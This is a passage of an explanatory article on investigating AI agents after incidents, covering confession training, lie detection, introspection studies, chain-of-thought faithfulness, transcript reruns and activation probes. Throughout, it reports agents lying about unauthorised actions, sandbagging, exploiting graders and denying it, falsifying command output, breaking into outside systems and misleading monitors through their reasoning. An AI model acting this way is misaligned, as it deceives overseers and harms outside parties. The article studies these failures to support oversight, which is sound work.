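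Later work gives reasons for caution about lie detection. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that models had produced themselves. In new kinds of cases, these detectors barely did better than models that had only been given a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many of the models trained to lie as test cases do not believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad detection results hard to interpret.

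Wang and colleagues also tried to create a channel reserved for honesty, like the one for serious statements discussed earlier. They trained models to be truthful inside special tags, and in one version also trained them to lie about the same questions in ordinary replies. None of these attempts worked better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it to use the tags. When a model had learned to tell a lie in its ordinary replies, it tended to tell the same lie inside the tags.

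*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separated the honest report from the original answer more thoroughly. The method trains a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model works. Once the model has answered, the software switches these weights on and prompts the model to review its answer and give a pass or a fail. The extra weights cannot affect the original answer, so developers can train them to flag problems as readily as they like without making the model less useful.

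Dietz and colleagues needed example reviews but did not know why a model had answered as it did. They therefore had each model do the same task under a neutral prompt and under one that encouraged misconduct, such as flattering the user. An outside model saw both prompts and both answers, then wrote the review. The review could include information that a reader of one answer would not have, which should discourage the reviewer from guessing what an outsider would say.

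The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its grader and to deny doing so. For example, it learned that its grader favored answers that mentioned countries' populations. The model never admitted exploiting a flaw when asked to review its own answers. With the extra weights switched on, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. It often named the invented flaw, which an outsider could not have worked out from the answer.

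The paper's abstract compares the method's 96% overall accuracy with a baseline of near zero, but that baseline covers only the affected answers. A model that always denies misconduct is right about every clean answer, so its overall accuracy in this test was 50%. An ordinary Llama model with no inside knowledge of the flaws reached 72%. Split personality training still did much better than either.

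The reviewer was poor at spotting fabricated statistics unless its training had covered them. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly also got it to pass harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review request protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but did not help a Gemma model. Dietz and colleagues have not shown that keeping the reviewer separate improves its honesty. They could test this by training the main model on the same reviews, presented as answers to an ordinary follow-up question.

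### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic carried out the study by Wang and colleagues, has assessed it alongside OpenAI's study and the one by Li and colleagues. Marks finds clear evidence that training can correct dishonesty and that the improvement carries over to new situations, but only if the training includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. This could explain why training GPT-4.1 only to admit false answers did so little, since the model already admitted them when asked. Marks hopes that a channel reserved for honesty will work one day but sees no clear success so far.

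Marks suspects that OpenAI's training made confessions more thorough rather than more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. The tests gave the model a reason to misbehave, but not clearly a reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers examined the trained model's incorrect confessions and found no deliberate omissions. At Marks's suggestion, they also checked the model without this training and found none.

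The OpenAI team accepts that thoroughness may explain much of the improvement but thinks honesty may have improved too. They point to the experiment with the weak judge, in which the model learned to deceive its grader and yet confessed more. But they did not repeat that experiment without confession training, and Marks doubts that the model would have confessed any less. Until someone runs that comparison, Marks's reading seems safer, because tests in which the untrained model was not lying can't show that training makes a model stop lying. A more thorough report is still valuable when an agent has overlooked something, but it is less reassuring when the agent has something to hide.

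### Where self-reports fail

A model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the model did not realise it had made a mistake or because the instructions were ambiguous. The blogger abhishuoza tested this in a small-scale reproduction of the method. Models without confession training often misreported the lengths of their sentences, but most of these errors disappeared when the prompt told them to number every word before reporting. An investigator can similarly ask the agent to count the records again or reopen the ticket before it answers.

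Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem, because a model that confesses judges its conduct against its own understanding of its instructions. Suppose the ticket said to clear out old accounts, and the agent took this to include customers who had not ordered for a year. It could honestly report that it had complied. The investigator should compare the agent's list of objectives with the original instructions before considering whether the agent met those objectives.

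Pressure to hide misconduct is harder to deal with. The blogger's trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, stayed honest when its instructions said that the reviewer liked confident answers or that failures would count against its score. But when the blogger ordered it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it reported only about 3% of its failures. Whoever controls the prompt can therefore get the model to hide most of its failures, so an investigator needs to see the complete prompt as well as the confession.

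*The Agent Knew* (2026) studied agents that had taken an unauthorised action after reading the fact that made it unauthorised. Across 1,081 such violations, agents that asked for permission after acting went on to give a false report 70% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. Showing agents the true activity log before they reported reduced lying only from 80% to 71% among agents that had asked late, so missing information was not the main cause.

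Those results come from four open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. More advanced agents tended to make up an authorisation before acting. In the deleted-records case, the agent could therefore have invented a ticket that the log mentions before the deletion. The investigator still has to find the ticket itself before treating that log line as proof that the agent was following orders.

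The training studies provide little evidence about a model with a strong motive of its own. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 its secret objectives in the prompt, and acknowledge that telling a model to keep quiet may be a weak incentive. They also caution that a model that acquired its objective during training may behave differently and may be unable to put that objective into words. The model Dietz and colleagues tested is closer to having such a motive, since it had learned to conceal what it was doing, but they tested only one such model.

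### Use in the models of 2026

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wanted to include confessions throughout OpenAI's main reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge does not need an answer key. They hoped that doing so would stop models from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then that it had trained any released model this way.

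The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes monitoring of the model's actions and chain of thought but does not mention confessions. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Confessions could help, though the improved confession training seemed to do worse on the sandbagging test.

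Someone with a statement from a current model should therefore not assume that the model was trained to confess or that the 4.4% figure applies to it. They can ask the developer whether that version had this training, what share of its violations it confessed in tests, and how often it confessed to things it had not done. Even without that information, they can usefully ask the model for a report in the same form, since GPT-5 Thinking gave fairly good ones before OpenAI trained it to confess.

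## Finding out whether the model can know what it reports

An honest report is useful only if the model has some way of knowing what it reports. Courts apply the same condition to people. Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, witnesses may testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that they have personal knowledge of it. The official note says that for anything the senses can perceive, a witness must have had an opportunity to observe it and must actually have observed it. A bystander who was facing the other way cannot testify that a van ran a red light, however sincerely she believes it did.

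A human witness can meet this requirement through her own testimony. If she says she was standing on the corner watching the traffic, that is normally enough, because everyone knows that people can see traffic from a corner. But nobody can assume that a model can look into its own workings and find its reason for doing something, so its claim to have done this is just another self-report. Researchers have therefore had to test whether models have this ability.

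In the deleted-records case, the agent might say that it ran a delete command, that it did so because of a ticket, and that it was confident at the time. The transcript shows the command, but the reason and the confidence, if they exist anywhere, are in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing your own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your expression or words. Without something similar, a model can tell an investigator no more about its reasons than an outsider who has read the same transcript.

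### Whether a model knows its own habits

A safety reviewer would like to ask the agent whether it would delete records again. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models could answer such questions. Across nine evaluations of behaviour such as cheating, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies, they measured how each model's behaviour varied between situations and asked it to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this, but it did, and more often in some subjects than in others.

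When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, which suggests they were using general knowledge about AI systems. Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, a separate model also predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did. Frontier models showed no clear improvement over smaller ones.

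The models were also biased in their own favour, estimating their rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The reviewer should therefore give little weight to any assurance from the agent that it would never delete records without permission.

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so it seemed to have information that the record of its behaviour did not contain. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the model could have done this by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and reporting that. An agent with this ability might predict its next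 action well but still be unable to say what caused its last one.

Training of this kind can also change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but these partly described how they had behaved before the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports more hopefully that when models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations kept up with changes in their behaviour, even though the explanations used in training stayed the same.

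Models can also describe habits they learned in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In a study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, models learned to give each factor in a decision a randomly chosen weight and then reported the weights accurately. This is a strong test because common sense would not help anyone guess random weights. But the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it. A model that can describe its habits may therefore still be unable to explain how it made a particular decision.

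Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in models that had not been trained to have it, and found none. They compared models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes another case, in which a model seemed to report one of its own settings correctly. Song and colleagues found that the model was relying on clues in the text that anyone could have used.

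### Reasons given afterwards

When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces its explanation in a new computation, with the answer included in the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever led to the original answer. The model could work out a plausible reason from the answer alone.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with the same everyday theories an observer would use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models by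 Miles Turpin and colleagues. When every example in the prompt had the correct answer in first position, the models tended to choose the first answer to the next question as well. When asked why, they generally gave reasons that did not mention the pattern.

Courts let people testify about their own intentions even though people sometimes get them wrong, so it would be inconsistent to ignore every explanation from a model just because some are invented. An investigator needs to know how much the explanations reveal and whether an outsider could have supplied the same information.

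The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, both with and without seeing its explanation. On balance, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model was explaining itself.

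A model's own explanations did only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better on this measure than explanations written by other models that had reached the same decision. The advantage was consistent and appeared even in models that write no reasoning before they answer, so it may reflect some privileged access. But most of the benefit came from information an outsider could have provided.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model that gave them, were worse than none because they misled all five of the models making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. These models had no obvious reason to hide how they had decided, but an agent explaining a deletion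 might.

A self-critical explanation can be as unreliable as a defensive one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to explain their mistakes in judging which text a teenager had written. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 of them by thanking the user. It described the bias more fluently than the other models did, but it was also the most affected by it. An investigator who hears an agent admit to "overconfidence" should not assume that the agent has identified the cause of its mistake.

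### Whether the chain of thought gives the real cause

The reasoning a model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought, may be better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states what influenced the answer. They ask a question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

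*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user. A model's family and training method predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

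Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers to users. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), puts the rate at which models acknowledged a hint only in their thinking at 55.4%. An investigator who has an agent's final message but not its reasoning may therefore be missing the most informative part.

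These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Models may also acknowledge some influences more readily than others. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A good record of mentioning suspicious instructions would therefore not show that a model mentions ordinary influences.

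If an agent discussed the ticket in its reasoning before it deleted anything, that is good evidence that the ticket was at least available to it as a reason. The ticket could still have influenced an agent that never mentioned it. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, reading more transcripts cannot settle whether a model used information that it did not mention. That would require examining the model's computation.

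### Planting a thought and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether self-reports depend on internal states by adding patterns that represent concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. While adding such a pattern, Lindsey told the model that it might contain an injected thought and asked whether it noticed one.

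At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, so the report had to depend on its internal state and not on reading its own output. But the model also added details about how the thought felt that nobody could verify. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

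Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to delete the records. Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude tended to call the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intentional if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in Claude's activations from before the reply. A model can therefore use its earlier internal states to judge what it intended, but it can also claim an intention that someone else planted.

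Singh and colleagues argue that a model in the injected-thought experiments might notice that something is odd without recognising that the oddity is in its own activations. They tested this with open-weight models by adding a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. The models that had seemed to succeed at Lindsey's task often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and neither, they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, which might do better.

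Noticing an injected concept also seems to be a different ability from naming it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something has happened but guess at what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants guessed at their reasons. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms in open-weight models. If this holds more widely, an agent could be right that something unusual affected its decision but wrong about what it was.

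In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that left less room for guessing. They planted a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three models to name the position. The models were right between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. This is good evidence of some access to internal states, but the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. One model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, also wrongly reported a change in about 37% of the trials without one.

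Training also affects what models report about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at first and 63.8% after the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3% with this change. The researchers suggest that models learn during training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses accurate reports too. A model's denial that anything unusual happened inside it is therefore weak evidence.

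Even a model that reports its internal states well may have access to only a small part of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identified the part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that the model could readily put into words. This part made up only about 6–7% of the variance in the activation pattern for a typical concept, but it largely controlled what the model reported. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in this part, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

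Information that a model can't report can still affect what it does. For instance, Claude could correctly continue a passage in the past tense without the idea of "past" ever appearing in the information it could report. Similarly, an agent that decides to delete a file might honestly give the only reason it can put into words, although something else influenced the decision more.

### What the agent in the deleted-records case can know

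The agent can say which commands it ran, which tickets it opened and in what order by reading its transcript rather than remembering, so its account can only be as accurate as the transcript. On long jobs, the surrounding software may shorten earlier parts of the transcript to save space, so the agent reads a summary of them. Either way, the engineer should check the original log.

The agent's knowledge at the time of the deletion is harder to establish. The transcript can show that the words "live customer data" were in the agent's context before it acted, but not that they affected its decision. The agent can only reconstruct its reason, perhaps helped slightly by privileged access to its own internal states. Its account is still useful as a hypothesis. If the agent says a line in the ticket led to the deletion, the engineer knows which line to investigate.

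The transcript does not record internal states such as confidence, or the panic the Replit agent claimed. None of these experiments shows that a model can report such states reliably during ordinary work. A court or reviewer should give these reports almost no weight unless other evidence supports them, such as readings from a probe of the model's activations.

A new copy of the agent that has not seen the transcript knows nothing about the deletion. If the engineer tells it that an agent deleted some records and asks why, it will answer with a general theory of why AI agents do such things. If the engineer instead asks the copy why it deleted the records itself, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the answer will be more flattering, though no better informed.

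If the new copy is the same version of the model and receives the complete transcript, including the standing instructions and any hidden reasoning, it should compute nearly the same activations as the original did. In principle, it would have about as much access to the original's reasons as the original has in its own conversation, though no published experiment appears to have compared the two copies' access directly. A missing tool result or a summary in place of the full text could change the activations, and a later version of the model would compute different ones even from identical text.

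The engineer may do better with a different model if the task is only to interpret the record. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outside model made better use of a model's history than the model itself did. Such a model resembles an expert witness, whom Rule 602 allows to give opinions about events they did not see. Its opinion depends on the quality of the record and of its analysis, and it should not claim to know what the original agent was thinking.

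The engineer should save an exact copy of the original conversation before asking the agent anything, because each question becomes part of the text the agent uses to produce its later answers. If the first question is "Did the ticket tell you to delete these records?", the agent may adopt that explanation even if the ticket had nothing to do with the deletion.

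## Questioning the system and checking its account

Once a copy of the conversation is saved, the engineer can start questioning the system. The checks on whether its answers are true start with the records and end with the model's activations. Two investigations published in 2026 used most of these checks and show how much each one can establish.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned about the attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for the evaluator METR and the third for Redwood Research. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their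 instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

### Saving the model as well as the logs

The engineer should save the complete record of the run and the model's exact version and settings, and keep the copies somewhere the agent cannot write to.

Delay can damage this evidence. The OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board on one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

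The three researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, most of them incomplete. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The same test works on any two records that should match. In the deleted-records case, the engineer could pick 100 deletions from the database's own log and look for each one in the agent's transcript.

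Investigators also need access to the model itself. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it afterwards and barred its own researchers from using it. Because of this understandable precaution, Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written but could not question them. A company can take a dangerous model out of service and still let investigators question it under tight security.

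### Comparing the account with the records

The next step is to check each claim in the agent's account against a record that the agent did not produce. In the deleted-records case, the task-tracking system should show who created the ticket and who edited it. An agent with permission to write tickets could have created this one itself, so finding the ticket is not enough.

Investigators used records to answer many questions about the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues established from the message board and transcripts that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's records supported part of the timeline. The company reported shutting the agents out on July 13, which is when the transcripts show them losing access. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate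 its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Even a log of commands and results can be false. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified what a command appeared to do. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" seems to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, though they acknowledge that more skilful falsification would be harder to find. A log entry is therefore more trustworthy if it comes from a system the agent could not reach, such as a separate database server.

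The agents' motives were harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as seeking information about the software that would score their test. But this reasoning is the agents' own account, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

Anthropic learned how risky it can be to rely on a model's account of its own beliefs. In July it said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, a claim found repeatedly in the models' chains of thought. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Nobody disputed the records of what the models had done. For example, Claude Mythos 5 had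 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic had to use other methods to investigate whether the model really believed those systems were simulated.

### Asking again in different ways

Anthropic's investigators cut a saved transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answer. They could repeat this as often as they liked, because every attempt started from the same text.

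Mythos 5 was asked at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero by the time the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later, although the evidence it saw still suggested that the internet was real. Someone who asked only at the end would have heard a confident denial and missed the earlier admissions.

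The wording of a question can also change the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when investigators described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. An investigator should therefore ask an open question first, then more specific ones, and record the exact wording of each question with its answer.

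Follow-up questions can expose contradictions. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two answers could not have been honest. The model might have changed its mind, but the question gave it no new evidence about the internet.

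Pressing a model can also produce an admission that reveals little about what it believed earlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The investigators then asked who had granted it, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. This shows that the model could not name a source for its authority, but the question was strongly leading, so the concession is weak evidence that the model knew during the attack that it had no permission.

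Investigators can also question separate copies of a model that have not seen the rest of the case. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. These figures are not fully comparable, because the investigators asked the copies directly, whereas the original did not address the question in 27% of its actions. But it described its surroundings as simulated in the other 72%, so the context had affected how it read the evidence.

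The copies were useful because they lacked the original's context. They were not independent witnesses, though, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Ten matching answers from them are more like one witness repeating herself. Investigators also have to keep the copies from communicating. OpenAI's agents set up their message board even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

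### Why a consistent story proves little

Lawyers ask a witness the same thing twice partly because a liar who forgets the details will contradict himself. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work on language models. They told five models to give false answers to questions on trivia, translation and mathematics, and to keep up the deception. After a model's first lie, they gave it an unrelated task and then asked a reworded or related question.

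When its system prompt contained an instruction to deceive, OpenAI's o1 lied again in response to a follow-up question 91% of the time, and about three-quarters of those second lies were consistent with the first. When GPT-4o lied twice, its answers were consistent up to 88% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied readily at first but deceived again in only 7% to 8% of their follow-up answers. A single follow-up question would therefore have exposed nearly all of those two models' lies, but only about a third of o1's.

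These models are now old, and the one most like current systems is o1, which reasons before it answers. An investigator should assume that a capable model can keep a false story consistent for at least one more question. An honest model that has misread a ticket will also give the same wrong answer each time.

Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, but they do not prove dishonesty. Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to an identical question can differ by chance. A better test is to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often the model gives each answer.

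### Changing one fact and running the task again

An investigator can also test an explanation without relying on the model's answers. If an agent says it acted because of a certain fact, the investigator can change that fact in the saved transcript, run the model again from that point and see whether it acts differently.

Opus 4.7 had said that its target was a real company but that it had permission to attack. Anthropic tested both claims by editing the transcript.

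| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Banner on the system saying access is not permitted | 23% |
| Forceful note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not. This supports the model's account of which factors influenced it, even though the model was wrong about having permission.

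The same method produced evidence against Mythos 5. Just as it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, these doubts should have made it attack less often. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from using its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Its belief in the simulation may therefore have mattered, but only when the model had no doubt that its target was real.

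Reruns can also show that a model's original behaviour was unusual. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When investigators reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

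In the deleted-records case, the engineer could rerun the agent on a copy of the database, with the ticket removed or changed to cover only test accounts. Suppose the agent deletes the customer records in 90 of 100 runs with the original ticket. If it still deletes them in 88 of 100 runs without the ticket, the ticket explains very little. If it deletes them in only 5, the agent's explanation is probably right, whether or not the agent could observe its own reasons.

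The engineer has to make such changes carefully. A reminder of the exercise's limits made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Reruns also start from whatever the model had already done, and they often rely on another model to invent the results of the original model's next commands. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But reruns seem to be better evidence of what caused an action, since they do not depend on the model knowing its reasons or reporting them honestly.

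### Using a second model as examiner or opponent

Investigators often need a second model because there is too much for people to read. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. They say they could not have done the work without the model in the time they had.

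The analysis agents also made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The first analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, checking the first, suggested that the summary might have made the conduct sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the conduct.

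GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to using a participant as an analyst, and one asked whether the team could have used another company's model. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed a lie. A model from a different developer would at least be less likely to share the habits of the agents under investigation.

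A suspect model's reasoning can also mislead a second model that reviews it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the chain of thought led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator should therefore have the second model judge the actions before it reads the first model's explanation. The explanation is still worth reading afterwards. The same monitor flagged the research model's incident, but would probably have missed it if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

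In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges did not have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

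Another 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by Kenton and colleagues, found that AI judges did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Results were mixed on other kinds of task. An engineer who has not read an enormous transcript is in a similar position to the judges who benefited, because the debaters would have information the engineer lacks. One model could argue that the ticket caused the deletion and another that it did not, with software checking every log entry they cite. But these experiments used questions with known answers, and debaters cannot supply a fact missing from the records.

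### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier used to look for signs of lying in a model's activations instead of its words. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how researchers build one. They took about 200 short factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They had the model Gemma 2 9B produce each statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Each time, they recorded the activations at one layer of the network.

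The words were the same under both instructions, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe would not learn whether the finished statement was true. They averaged the rest and fitted a formula that multiplies each activation value by a weight and adds up the results. A high score on a new answer suggests an intention to deceive.

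This standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. AUC is the chance that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. The results varied widely. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, but 0.374 on a set of questions from the MASK benchmark that pressured the model to lie. On those questions it did worse than guessing because it tended to give honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones.

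In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model departing from its role. Another probe, built from an instruction to tell outright lies, classified the answer correctly.

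The researchers therefore trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten collections. Picking the best specialised probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, which an investigator could not do. In a fairer test, they used artificial examples whose kind of deception they knew in advance, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

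An investigator who uses a probe has to guess what kind of lie to look for, and a low score may mean only that the guess was wrong. The main results come from one small model answering questions, so they are weak evidence about agents. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which usually only the developer has unless the weights are public. Since a probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, investigators should not expect it to catch an agent that has sincerely misread a ticket.

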